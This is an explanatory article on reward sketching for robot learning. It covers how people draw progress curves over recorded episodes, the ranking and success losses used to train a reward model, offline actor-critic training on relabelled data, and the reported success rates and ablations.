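# Learning rewards from human annotations of episodes: reward sketching and its successors

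## Why rewards are learned from recorded behaviour

Reward sketching specifies a robot's task through human judgment of recorded attempts. A person watches a video of the robot and draws a curve showing how far the task has advanced at each moment. A neural network learns to predict these curves, and its predictions become the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the method for robot arms that handle blocks, cloth and USB keys. Other groups have since asked people to annotate similar recordings in other ways, such as by clicking, marking stage boundaries or noting setbacks.

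One task in that work is to stack a green block on a red one. The arm reaches into a basket 35 centimetres square and has 20 seconds to finish. Ten times a second, its controller receives camera images and readings from the arm's sensors and outputs an action that specifies how to move and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. The full sequence of observations and actions, 200 steps long, is an *episode*. Suppose that in one episode the gripper closes on the green block after 6 seconds, drops it at 11, picks it up again at 14 and sets it on the red block at 19.

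The *policy* is the rule that chooses each action from the observations, and here it is a neural network. Sometimes a person steers the arm instead, with a special mouse or a virtual-reality controller, and that episode is called a *demonstration*. About 15% of the demonstrations in the data of Cabi and colleagues end with the task incomplete.

The *reward* is a number $r_t$ for each time step $t$, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

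$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the *discount*, is usually slightly below 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines reinforcement learning as the search for the policy whose episodes have the highest average return.

### A task that keeps no score

In a video game, the score can supply the reward $r_t$, but stacking two blocks in a basket produces no score. One of the camera images that the stacking policy receives is 80 by 128 pixels, and to compute the reward, a program would have to determine from those pixels whether the green block is on top of the red one or just in front of it.

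Engineers can write a reward by hand for some tasks, such as grasping. Cabi and colleagues point to an earlier project in which seven robots collected over 580,000 grasps. A reward for stacking is harder to write. One previous system found its blocks by reading QR codes, so it worked only with a fixed set of cubes. Every further task would need its own detector, and the detectors break easily. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) wrote scripted checks for simple instructions in a virtual house, such as putting one object next to another, and found them laborious to create and brittle. Agents trained on the scripted rewards did well on the scripted tests but struggled when people gave them instructions of their own.

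People can usually see at a glance whether the block is stacked, and Cabi and colleagues relied on a human operator to judge success in their final tests. But a person cannot score everything a learning system does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) estimates that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score directly. Like reward sketching, it uses a *reward model*, a network that learns from a limited number of human judgments and predicts the reward everywhere else.

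### Reward at the end or at every step

The simplest judgment is whether the task succeeded. If the imagined episode gets a single reward of 1 at the moment of stacking, with $\gamma = 0.99$, its return is $0.99^{190}$, or about 0.15. Without the drop, the arm might have finished at 12 seconds, for a return of about 0.30. The drop therefore lowers the return by delaying the stacking, but the return doesn't show which action caused the delay, because all 190 actions before the stacking, including the bad one at 11 seconds, lead up to the same reward. Failed episodes are even less informative, since the return is zero whether the arm let go of the block in the last second or never touched it.

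*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome, and a reward given only at success (a *sparse* reward) makes it hard. In stacking, for example, the gripper has to grasp the green block in a way that lets it put the block down safely several seconds later. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that the difficulty grows with the length of the task, because successes become rare and the robot makes more decisions before it gets any feedback. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *ARM*, their work on folding towels.

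A *dense* reward gives a number at every step, so picking up the block immediately raises the reward and dropping it immediately lowers it. The gain over a sparse reward can be large. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares real robots trained for 30 minutes with a sparse reward alone and with an added reward for changes in estimated progress. The addition raised average success from 23.3% to 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three easier manipulation tasks. In simulation, it raised average success by about 18 percentage points across 40 tasks. These are the developers' own comparisons, and the results on the easier tasks show that a sparse reward can also be useful on its own.

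A dense reward requires a harder judgment than a yes-or-no answer about whether the block is stacked. It is much less clear how far along the task is at 8 seconds, when the block is in the air and about to fall, and the same image can mean different things depending on what the robot has done before.

### Stored episodes without rewards

A robot arm wears out, and it can't run many times faster than real time as a simulated game can. *Offline RL*, which Cabi and colleagues call by its older name, batch RL, avoids this problem by learning from stored episodes, without new interaction during training. It also allows data from one task to be used for another. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make a soup with onions and carrots from stored experience of making two other soups, one with onions and meat, the other with carrots and cucumbers. Cabi and colleagues therefore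 kept recordings of everything their robots did, whatever its purpose or quality. The recordings came to over 400 hours and included the output of a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times.

An offline RL algorithm takes in transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t)$, which consist of a state, the action taken there, the next state and the reward. A robot's logs contain only the first three. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) defines its problem as a dataset without rewards in which only selected states receive a label. Even logged rewards would be little help with a new task, because the reward depends on the goal. For example, a gripper holding the green block in the air has finished a lifting task but is only halfway through a stacking task.

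Each new task therefore needs new rewards for the whole store, and at ten steps a second, 400 hours is more than 14 million steps. *Relabelling* makes this feasible. People annotate a small share of the episodes, a reward model learns from their annotations, and the model then predicts a reward for every stored step, including steps from other tasks. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) follows the same steps with even fewer annotations. Relabelling remains current practice. In *Dream2Reward* (2026), a frozen reward model labels every transition in 100 episodes per task, a mixture of demonstrations and the policy's own successes and failures.

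Imitation needs no rewards. In *behavioural cloning*, a policy learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. This requires consistent, good demonstrations of the specific task, so most of a mixed store of episodes goes unused, and the resulting policy generally does no better than the person it copies. Mistakes can also compound, because one wrong action can carry the policy into situations that the data never covered, where it makes more. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound in which the number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length. Offline RL also suffers from this shift between stored and new behaviour, but given rewards, it can still use poor episodes by learning which of their actions to avoid.

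*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how much a policy's success can depend on the rewards used to train it. Four reward models relabelled the same 150 robot demonstrations, and the same offline RL algorithm trained a policy on each version. Success rates ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%. The ranking deserves some caution, because there were only ten trials per task on three tasks and the paper's own model scored highest, but the spread is too wide to be explained by luck.

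### Comparing clips and scoring live

Annotating a stored episode is only one way to get human judgment into a reward model. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model $\hat r$ treats the answer as a matter of probability. If $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ are the predicted rewards summed over clips $A$ and $B$, then

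$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}}$$

so that a difference of 1 in predicted reward means a 73% chance of preferring the better clip. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the answers. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and 700 comparisons brought simulated robots close to what they achieved with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. The method did need a steady supply of fresh clips: when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the results were poor.

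In the other approach, a person watches the agent live and scores it as it acts. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework of 2009, the agent learns to predict the person's scores and chooses actions accordingly. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended it to image input with an agent that takes whichever action has the highest predicted score and looks no further ahead. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out that a person who approves of an action already has its later effects in mind. With 15 minutes of feedback, the agent of Warnell and colleagues played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. The approach's weakness is that scores always arrive late, so the system has to guess what each one was for. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) uses a separate "credit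 assigner" module for this. Warnell and colleagues spread each score evenly over the period from 4 to 0.2 seconds before it, which is 38 steps on the stacking robot. A trainer who reacted to the drop at 11.5 seconds would therefore also mark down several seconds of good carrying. Trainers also make mistakes, get tired and have to be present while the agent learns.

### What annotation within one episode offers

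With a recording, the annotator can pause, go back and mark the frame where a block slipped, so nobody has to model the annotator's reaction time. The annotation also carries information that a single judgement of the whole episode lacks. Konyushkova and colleagues note that a success label for an episode implies that some of its frames show success but doesn't indicate which ones. Nie and colleagues make a similar point about preferences between whole episodes, since a failed attempt may keep part of its progress and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery.

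The annotator also does not need a second, comparable episode. The Interactive Agents Team gave this as its reason for abandoning comparisons between episodes. Its recordings were five-minute interactions in which people set whatever tasks they liked, so two interactions were too different for it to make sense to ask which was better. Starting both from the same conditions would not have helped much, because long interactions diverge anyway and starting conditions are hard to control on physical robots. Annotators instead compared moments within one interaction. The argument is strong for long, open-ended episodes but weaker for short clips of a single task. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally began from different situations, and people could still compare them.

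Comparing clips also keeps an advantage over sketching on tasks that have no end point, because a sketch records progress towards a goal. Cabi and colleagues concede that cyclical behaviour such as walking would be hard to sketch, and repeated backflips would presumably be no easier. Zhang and colleagues also describe dense human annotation as expensive and subjective, especially for long tasks that a robot can complete in several valid ways. Much of the later work tries to ask annotators for less, or to ask them something easier to answer. The table applies six formats to the episode with the dropped block.

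| Format | What a person does | Result for the stacking episode |
|---|---|---|
| Curve (reward sketch) | Draws progress from 0 to 1 over the whole video | Rises to the first grip at 6 s, falls at 11 s, climbs again and reaches the success zone at 19 s |
| Success labels | Marks the time steps that show the finished task, or only that the episode succeeded | 0 until 19 s, 1 from then on |
| Progress marks | Clicks on moments of visible advance or regress | Positive at 6, 14 and 19 s; negative at 11 s |
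| Stage labels | Marks where one subtask ends and the next begins | Picking up gives way to stacking at 6 s or, counting from the recovery, at 14 s |
| Direction labels | Classes each short segment as advancing, stalling or setting back the task | "Sets back" around 11 s; "advances" around 6, 14 and 19 s |
| Event annotations | Records a stall, setback or recovery, and the earlier moment to compare it with | Setback at 11 s, compared with the grip just before; recovery at 14 s |

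## Reward sketching: drawing a progress curve and learning from it

The sketching interface shows a video with an empty box beneath it. The box has time on its horizontal axis and progress on its vertical axis, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Moving the cursor along the box shows the video frame at that moment, so annotators can go back and forth through the episode (*scrubbing*) and draw the curve as they go, instead of stopping at each frame to enter a number. Cabi and colleagues store the resulting *reward sketch* as one value $s(x_t)$ between 0 and 1 for each frame $x_t$, which includes everything the robot's cameras and sensors recorded at that time step.

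A green band at the top of the box marks success. Annotators must keep the curve inside the band whenever the task is complete and below it otherwise. The paper reports no other rule about height, so annotators decide for themselves how high the curve should be when, for example, the gripper has just closed on the green block. DeepMind's patent application for the system, *Data-Driven Robot Control* (Cabi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), includes a drawing of the interface in which one point of the curve lies far below the success region because the arm hasn't touched any object yet. The project's website, *data driven robotics*, has a version of the interface that visitors can try on a stacking video. Another box at the bottom shows the predictions of the reward model, which is still in training, for the same video, so visitors can compare its curve with their own.

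One annotator can sketch hundreds of frames a minute, according to Cabi and colleagues. Even at 200 frames a minute, the low end of that range, a full stacking episode takes one minute, and the 1,201 episodes that people sketched for the stacking task would take about 20 hours. Other annotators might not be as fast, though. Cabi and colleagues describe theirs only as "human experts". In one of the three published peer reviews from the 2020 conference Robotics: Science and Systems, the reviewer complains that the paper never discusses the annotators' practice and expertise, or the design of the interface.

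A sketch also contains many comparisons. The 200 values in one episode put 19,900 pairs of frames in order, whereas each answer that Christiano and colleagues collected ordered one pair of clips. The comparisons in a sketch aren't independent, because if the annotator draws one frame too high, all 199 pairs that include it may be affected.

### Which episodes people sketch

Annotators first sketch demonstrations of the new task. Most of these show the task being completed, so they give the reward model examples of high reward, and people find them easy to judge. The operator can also add some unsuccessful attempts. Annotators also sketch episodes from earlier tasks to expose the reward model to a wider range of situations, because it will later have to score every stored recording, and most of those look nothing like a demonstration.

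The database can attach any number of sketches to an episode, each for a different task. In the imagined episode with the dropped block, a curve for lifting would enter the green band as soon as the block is in the air, leave it when the block falls and return after the second grip. All of this would happen before the curve for stacking reaches the band. One peer reviewer doubted that episodes can always be reused this way, since a person may not know how to draw progress on one task over a recording of a completely different one. Lifting and stacking blocks in the same basket are similar enough to avoid this problem. For less similar tasks, the annotator can draw a low, flat line, but the model learns little from it, as the formulas below show.

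Cabi and colleagues also sketched episodes recorded from the policies they trained. They ran each policy on the robot and sketched some of its attempts before training the next one, paying special attention to episodes in which the reward model had given a high reward to the wrong behaviour. By the end, people had sketched 894 episodes for lifting the green block and 1,201 for stacking it. The team trained the reward model on about 90% of these and tested it on the rest.

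At most about 30% of the 2,095 sketched episodes can be demonstrations, because the store held only about 600 complete demonstrations of the two tasks together. Most of the rest are probably the policies' own attempts, although the paper gives no breakdown.

### Order and scale

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others but often used different scales. For example, one annotator might draw the first grip at 0.3 and another at 0.6, but both would place it above the empty gripper and below the finished stack.

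The obvious way to train a reward model would be *regression*, in which the network learns to output the drawn values. These two annotators would give it targets of 0.3 and 0.6 for almost the same image. Under the usual squared error, its best output would be the average, 0.45, which neither of them drew, and that output would shift if one of them sketched more episodes than the other. Cabi and colleagues make the same point in their patent application when they recommend ranking in particular for annotations from several people.

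A *ranking loss* uses only the order of the sketched values. It compares two frames from the same episode and penalises the network unless it scores the better one clearly higher. Both values come from one sketch, drawn by one person on one occasion, so differences in scale between annotators matter much less, though they still have some effect.

The paper gives little evidence for this choice. It reports no statistic for how well annotators agreed on order or how badly they disagreed on scale. It also doesn't test ranking against regression, since its comparisons between policies vary the stored data and the RL algorithm but keep the reward models fixed. The reasoning is plausible, but the robots' success doesn't show that regression would have failed.

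### The two losses

The reward model is a network $r_\psi$ with weights $\psi$, and $r_\psi(x)$ is its prediction for frame $x$. Training adjusts the weights to make two losses small. Both are *hinge losses*, which are zero as long as a condition holds and grow in proportion to the shortfall when it fails. The ranking loss of Cabi and colleagues applies to two frames from one episode, $b$ and $w$, of which the annotator drew $b$ higher. If $D = r_\psi(b) - r_\psi(w)$ is the lead that the model gives to the better frame, then

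$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \begin{cases} \max\{\mu_r - D,\; 0\} & \text{if } s(b) - s(w) > \mu_s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pair contributes to the loss only if the annotator's curve is more than $\mu_s = 0.2$ higher for $b$ than for $w$. Then the prediction for $b$ should exceed the prediction for $w$ by at least $\mu_r = 0.1$, and the loss equals any shortfall from that margin.

The success loss applies to single frames:

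$$\mathcal{L}_{success} = \begin{cases} \max\{\tau_{r1} - r_\psi(x),\; 0\} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau_s \\ \max\{r_\psi(x) - \tau_{r2},\; 0\} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau_s \end{cases}$$

A frame counts as successful if the annotator drew it above $\tau_s = 0.85$, which is presumably where the green band begins. The upper line then penalises any prediction below $\tau_{r1} = 0.9$. If the annotator drew the frame below 0.85, the lower line penalises any prediction above $\tau_{r2} = 0.7$. The total loss is

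$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rank} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{success}$$

with $\lambda = 10$.

| Constant | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_s$ | 0.2 | How far apart two frames must be in the sketch before their order counts |
| $\mu_r$ | 0.1 | How far apart their predictions must then be |
| $\tau_s$ | 0.85 | The sketched value above which a frame counts as successful |
| $\tau_{r1}$ | 0.9 | The lowest prediction without penalty for a successful frame |
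| $\tau_{r2}$ | 0.7 | The highest prediction without penalty for an unsuccessful frame |
| $\lambda$ | 10 | The weight of the success loss relative to the ranking loss |

The gap $\mu_s$ keeps small wobbles in a hand-drawn curve from producing training pairs. If the curve wavers between 0.50 and 0.55 while the arm carries the block, no two of those frames form a pair that counts. On a sketch that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, 64% of all pairs are far enough apart. A low, flat sketch of an unrelated episode, which might stay between 0.05 and 0.2, has no such pairs. The only remaining penalty is for predictions above 0.7, so the loss on that episode is the same whether a model predicts 0.1 for every frame or 0.6.

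The success loss ties the predictions to score thresholds that are the same in every episode. The ranking loss compares frames only within an episode, so on its own it would be just as small if the finished stack scored 0.9 in one recording and 0.5 in another. The success loss pushes every finished stack to score at least 0.9 and every unfinished one at most 0.7.

Because of the gap between those targets, a network that reproduced the annotator's curve perfectly would still incur a loss. For a frame drawn at 0.80, just short of success, the matching prediction of 0.80 is 0.10 too high, and multiplying by 10 gives a loss of 1.0. The losses therefore push the predictions for nearly finished and finished frames further apart than the annotator drew them. This helps reinforcement learning because the policy collects the predicted reward at every step. Suppose a policy holds the green block just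 above the red one for the last 50 steps of an episode. If the predictions meet their targets and later rewards count in full, it collects at most 35 over those steps, while a policy that has already finished collects at least 45.

The weight of 10 makes the success loss large even for small errors. The largest possible ranking loss for one pair is 1.1, when the worse frame has a prediction of 1 and the better one a prediction of 0. A successful frame with a prediction of 0.79, only 0.11 below its target, adds the same loss. The balance between the two losses over a training run also depends on how many pairs and single frames go into each step, which the paper does not specify.

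The patent application by Cabi and colleagues describes a variant with two thresholds on the sketch, one above which a frame counts as successful and one below which it counts as unsuccessful. If the thresholds differ, frames between them are left out of the success loss. That could help when the annotator wasn't sure, such as when the green block is resting on the red one but the gripper hasn't let go.

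### A worked example

Three frames from one episode show the gripper approaching the green block (A), the gripper holding the block (B), and the block on top of the red one (C). The annotator drew the progress curve at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for these frames, and the half-trained network predicts 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80.

All three pairs are more than 0.2 apart in the sketch, so each prediction should exceed the one below it by at least 0.1. The prediction for C exceeds those for A and B by 0.40 and 0.35, which is more than enough, and these two pairs add nothing. The prediction for B exceeds that for A by only 0.05, so this pair adds

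$$0.1 - (0.45 - 0.40) = 0.05$$

For the success loss, A and B are unsuccessful frames with predictions below 0.7, so they add nothing either. C is successful, and its prediction is $0.9 - 0.80 = 0.10$ short of the target. The total, with the terms simply added up, is

$$0.05 + 10 \times 0.10 = 1.05$$

Training changes each prediction in the direction that lowers this total. Raising the prediction for C by 0.01 lowers the total by 0.10. Raising the prediction for B by 0.01, or lowering the prediction for A by 0.01, lowers the total by 0.01.

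| Frame | Sketch | Prediction | Direction of push | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approaching | 0.2 | 0.40 | down | 1 |
| B: picked up | 0.5 | 0.45 | up | 1 |
| C: stacked | 0.9 | 0.80 | up | 10 |

Regression on the drawn values would push all three predictions in the same directions as the ranking loss, but with different strengths. A's prediction is furthest from its drawn value, by 0.20, so squared error would push it twice as strongly as C's and four times as strongly as B's, and would keep pushing it until it reached 0.2. The ranking loss stops pushing A and B once they are 0.1 apart. If A falls to 0.375, B rises to 0.475 and C rises to 0.90, the total ranking loss is zero, even though A is still 0.175 above its drawn value.

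Many other sets of predictions also have zero loss, including 0.05, 0.60 and 0.95. The sketch therefore determines the order of the frames and the position of success, but leaves much of the curve's shape undetermined. The shape the network learns depends on the other frames and episodes in its training data, because all predictions share the same weights and can't change independently.

### Whether the loss needs six constants

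One peer reviewer thought six constants were too many and suggested that the ranking loss use plain pairwise order instead of a numerical difference. Setting both margins to zero would not work well. With $\mu_s = 0$, every small wobble in the sketched curve would count as a judgement that one frame is better than another. With $\mu_r = 0$, a network that predicted the same reward for every frame would have zero ranking loss, because it would never rank a worse frame above a better one.

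The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips is a better alternative, because it turns a difference in predicted reward into a probability and needs no margin. For frames A and B, it gives a probability of only 51% that B is better, so training would push the two predictions apart. Training would keep doing so, though more weakly as the difference grows, because even a difference of 1, the largest that the reward model of Cabi and colleagues can produce, corresponds to a probability of just 73%. The hinge loss stops pushing the predictions apart once the order is clear. The reviewer's complaint is still partly justified, because the paper gives one value for each constant and no results for any other, so readers can't tell which constants matter.

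Another reviewer noted that people aren't always good at assigning reward values, and asked whether they could compare states from different time steps instead. In a sense, the ranking loss already does this. Annotators draw values, but apart from the success threshold, training uses them only to decide which of two frames is better and whether the difference is large enough to count. A sketch is a quick way to enter thousands of these comparisons. Someone who can order the frames but can't judge their values on a scale from 0 to 1 can still produce a useful sketch, as long as the differences they draw are large enough and the finished frames are in the green band.

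### The reward network

The reward network takes camera images and *proprioception*, the readings from the arm's own sensors, such as its joint positions. The images go through a *residual network*, a common type of image-processing network with shortcuts around its layers. A *spatial softmax* layer then turns each feature map into a pair of coordinates. For example, if a feature map responds strongly to green edges, its coordinates show roughly where those edges are in the image. This suits a task like stacking, in which progress depends mostly on where things are. Cabi and colleagues used the same kind of layer in the policy network, with 64 coordinate pairs for each camera, and found it important for their results.

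The sensor readings pass through simpler layers that bring them to a comparable scale, and the network combines them with the coordinates from the images. Its last step is a *sigmoid* function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which squeezes any number $z$ into the range between 0 and 1, the same range as the sketches. The robot's action isn't part of the input. If the gripper is holding the block, opening it and keeping it closed earn the same reward at that step, and the difference appears only in the following frames, when the block has fallen or is still in the air. The RL algorithm then has to trace the lower reward back to the action.

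The reward network also bases each prediction on a single frame, whereas the annotator has seen the whole video. In the dropped-block episode, the gripper is holding the green block in the air at 8 seconds and again at 15. Knowing that only the second attempt succeeds, an annotator might draw the earlier moment at 0.5 and the later one at 0.75. If the two frames were identical, the network would have to give both the same prediction. The pair would add 0.1 to the loss however long training continued, and it would not change the network, because the upward push for one frame and the downward push for the other would cancel out. Real frames always differ a little, so training can reduce the loss through any visible difference between them, such as a red block that the gripper nudged in the meantime, even if it has nothing to do with progress.

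The reward network's lack of memory causes more trouble when the current frame doesn't show how far the task has progressed. If the arm hides the green block from the cameras, the network can't use an earlier image to work out where the block is. A single image also doesn't show whether a block is rising or falling. If the task were to lift the block twice, the first and second lifts would look alike, so no memoryless network could reward them correctly. The policy does have memory, because its recurrent layers carry information from one step to the next. It can keep track of a hidden block, but it can't earn reward for anything the reward network can't detect in the current frame.

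For stacking, the same limitation is mostly an advantage. The reward can't rise merely because time has passed. It drops when the block falls and recovers when the gripper picks the block up again, regardless of how many attempts came before. The limitation also makes stored episodes easy to relabel, since the network can score each frame separately and in any order.

Once the reward network is trained, its predictions can replace even the sketches it learned from. Cabi and colleagues argue in their patent application that the model's prediction is likely to be more accurate than a single person's annotation, because the model has learned from many sketches. This makes sense for differences in scale, because the predictions put all episodes on a common scale that individual annotators don't share. It is less convincing for anything an annotator could tell only from the rest of the video.

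## Reward sketching on real robots

Reward sketching was one part of a training cycle that Cabi and colleagues ran on a single type of robot arm with a two-finger gripper. For each new task, they recorded demonstrations, sketched rewards for a sample of the stored episodes, trained a reward model and used it to relabel all the stored recordings. They then trained policies on this data with an offline RL algorithm, ran the policies on the robot and added the new recordings to the store. They went through this cycle two or three times per task.

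### From demonstrations to relabelled episodes

The store, which Cabi and colleagues call NeverEnding Storage, keeps video and sensor readings as files and lists each episode in a database with its operator, date, task and any tags. One peer reviewer of their paper could not see how this differed from existing databases. The database does seem ordinary, but keeping every failed or aimless episode turned out to matter a great deal.

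Operators could also take control from a policy mid-episode and hand it back later. Most of the stored episodes with human control were of this kind, which took less work than full demonstrations. Suppose a policy keeps knocking the red block away as it approaches. The operator can let it run up to that point, then take over and place the green block correctly. Once an annotator has sketched the episode, both the reward model and the next policy can learn from the situation where the last policy failed.

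The experiments used two parts of the store, one with rigid blocks and one with cloth. The block part has about 37,900 episodes (193 hours) in one version of the paper and 41,000 episodes (208 hours) in another. The cloth part has 41,200 episodes (215 hours). People sketched 894 episodes for lifting the green block and 1,201 for stacking, which are about 2% and 3% of the block episodes by either count. For lifting the cloth, they sketched 585 episodes, or about 1.4% of the cloth episodes.

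Relabelling supplies the rewards for all the episodes that annotators did not sketch. At 200 frames a minute, sketching 193 hours of recordings by hand would take about 580 hours for each task.

In each round, the team trained several policies in parallel for 400,000 updates each and briefly tried the most promising ones on the robot. Cabi and colleagues illustrate the progress with three stacking episodes, from policies trained on about 82%, 94% and 100% of the final data. The first policy picks up the green block but drops it, the second tries to stack it, and the third succeeds. The paper describes these episodes as typical but gives no success rates for the earlier rounds. Because the sketches and stored episodes increased together, the improvement could come from a better reward model, more data for the policy, or both.

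### Learning a policy without running the robot

The learning algorithm is similar to D4PG, which Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* for tasks with continuous actions, such as the speed and direction of a gripper. It is an *actor-critic* method, which trains two networks together. The *actor* is the policy $\pi$, and the *critic* $Q(x, a)$ estimates the return if the robot observes $x$, takes action $a$ and then follows the policy.

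The critic learns by comparing its estimate for one step with a target that uses its estimate for the next step:

$$y_t = r_\psi(x_t) + \gamma\, Q'(x_{t+1}, \pi'(x_{t+1}))$$

Here $r_\psi(x_t)$ is the reward model's prediction. $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are older copies of the critic and the actor, which the algorithm replaces only occasionally so that the target doesn't change with every update. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the older critic's estimate of the return from the next step is 20. The target is then $0.5 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.3$, so if the current critic's estimate is 18, the update raises it.

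The actor, in turn, shifts its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. If $\phi$ stands for the actor's weights, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(x)\; \nabla_a Q(x, a)\Big|_{a = \pi_\phi(x)}$$

The second factor shows how a small change in the action, such as moving the gripper slightly left, would change the estimated return. The first factor converts this into changes to the weights. The sketches influence the policy only indirectly, because the reward model learns from the sketches, the critic learns from the reward model, and the actor learns from the critic.

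All of this can happen without the robot, because $x_t$, $a_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ come from the store. But the action $\pi'(x_{t+1})$ in the target may be one that the robot never tried in that situation. If the critic overestimates that action's return, no new attempt will reveal the error. Many offline methods add a correction for this, but Cabi and colleagues did not. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives some support for leaving it out. It reports that algorithms without an explicit correction learned to play Atari games from 50 million stored steps per game, and argues that such algorithms can succeed if the dataset is large and diverse enough.

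The critic in D4PG is also *distributional*: it predicts how likely different returns are, not only their average. Suppose that when the gripper releases the green block above the red one, the green block stays on half the time, for a return of 45, and slides off the other half, for a return of 15. An ordinary critic learns the average, 30, which never occurs, while a distributional critic can put half its probability near 45 and half near 15. The actor still uses only the average, so the policy doesn't become more cautious, and any benefit comes from the critic learning better estimates.

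Cabi and colleagues added memory to both networks, using two recurrent layers with 256 units each. They trained the networks on sequences cut from the stored episodes, and the memory is blank at the start of each sequence. If a sequence begins at 12 seconds in the episode with the dropped block, the networks have no record of the drop at 11 seconds.

Most of the store comes from other tasks, so a random sample might contain little that is relevant to the new one. Each training batch therefore takes 75% of its data from the entire store and 25% from the target task. The target task's actual share is higher than 25% because the entire store also contains its episodes. Lifting cloth, for example, accounts for about 78 of the 215 hours in the cloth data. If every hour is equally likely to be sampled, the task makes up about half of an average batch, compared with 36% if the whole batch came from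 the entire store.

### Success rates

Cabi and colleagues tested the final block policies under three conditions. The *normal* condition used rectangular green blocks like those in the training data and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The *hard* condition used more varied green objects and smaller red ones in more varied places. In the *unseen* condition, the green objects had never appeared in training, but the red ones were large again. Each condition had ten starting positions, the same for every policy. The table also includes three *ablations*, in which the team each time removed one ingredient of the method and trained again.

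| Training | Lift: normal | Lift: hard | Lift: unseen | Stack: normal | Stack: hard | Stack: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| No random-motion data | 80% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Target-task data only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Critic not distributional | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on only ten starting positions. Six successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the true success rate. The drop from 60% to 40% between normal and hard stacking is a difference of two episodes, which could easily be chance. For lifting cloth, the policy succeeded in 74% of 50 episodes with random starting conditions, which gives a narrower interval of about 60% to 84%, but Cabi and colleagues report no ablations for that task.

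The block results also don't show an advantage over earlier systems. Cabi and colleagues cite a system by Zhu and colleagues that lifted blocks in 64% of attempts and stacked them in 35%. They also cite one by Jeong and colleagues that learned partly in simulation and stacked a fixed set of large blocks in 62%. Both stacking figures fall between 31% and 83%. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that the physical setups also differed.

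The paper's abstract also says that the policies sometimes outperform human operators. The evidence is one pair of stacking episodes in which a policy finishes sooner than a person. Without average times, this shows only that a policy can be faster on occasion, though copying demonstrations would be unlikely to achieve even that. In one of the videos on *data driven robotics*, an operator uses a second gripper to get in the robot's way. The policy had never encountered this in training, but it keeps trying until it has stacked the blocks, although nobody counted how often it succeeds under such interference.

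### What the ablations show

Policies that learned only from episodes of their own task succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts across both tasks, compared with 35 for the full method. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is surprising because these episodes are the most similar to the behaviour the policy should learn. Cabi and colleagues conclude that diversity in the training data seems essential. One plausible explanation is that episodes of a single task cover a narrow range of actions, so the critic can overestimate the value of actions outside that range. Recordings of other tasks give the critic more examples of actions that don't lead to success.

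However, restricting the data to one task also made the dataset smaller, and the paper doesn't compare it with an equally small dataset of mixed tasks. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. One peer reviewer asked for the opposite test, in which a policy would learn only from relabelled episodes of other tasks. The published results don't show how such a policy would perform.

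A script generated the random-motion data, in which the gripper usually moves through empty space but sometimes pushes an object or picks one up. Policies trained without these recordings succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts, compared with 35 of 60 for policies trained with them. Cabi and colleagues emphasise the largest difference, on lifting unseen objects, but that was five successes in ten attempts with the data against two in ten without it. The evidence for a benefit is weak, although the policies trained without random-motion data didn't do better in any of the six tests.

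Replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one reduced the successes to 8 in 60. The effect is clear but may depend on the setting. Barth-Maron and colleagues made the same change in systems that could gather new experience as they learned. It hurt most on some of their hardest simulated tasks and made little difference on a simulated manipulation task. Cabi and colleagues trained offline, where errors in the critic go uncorrected for longer, which may be why the choice of critic mattered more. One peer reviewer asked for details of the non-distributional version, which readers would need to judge how fair the comparison was.

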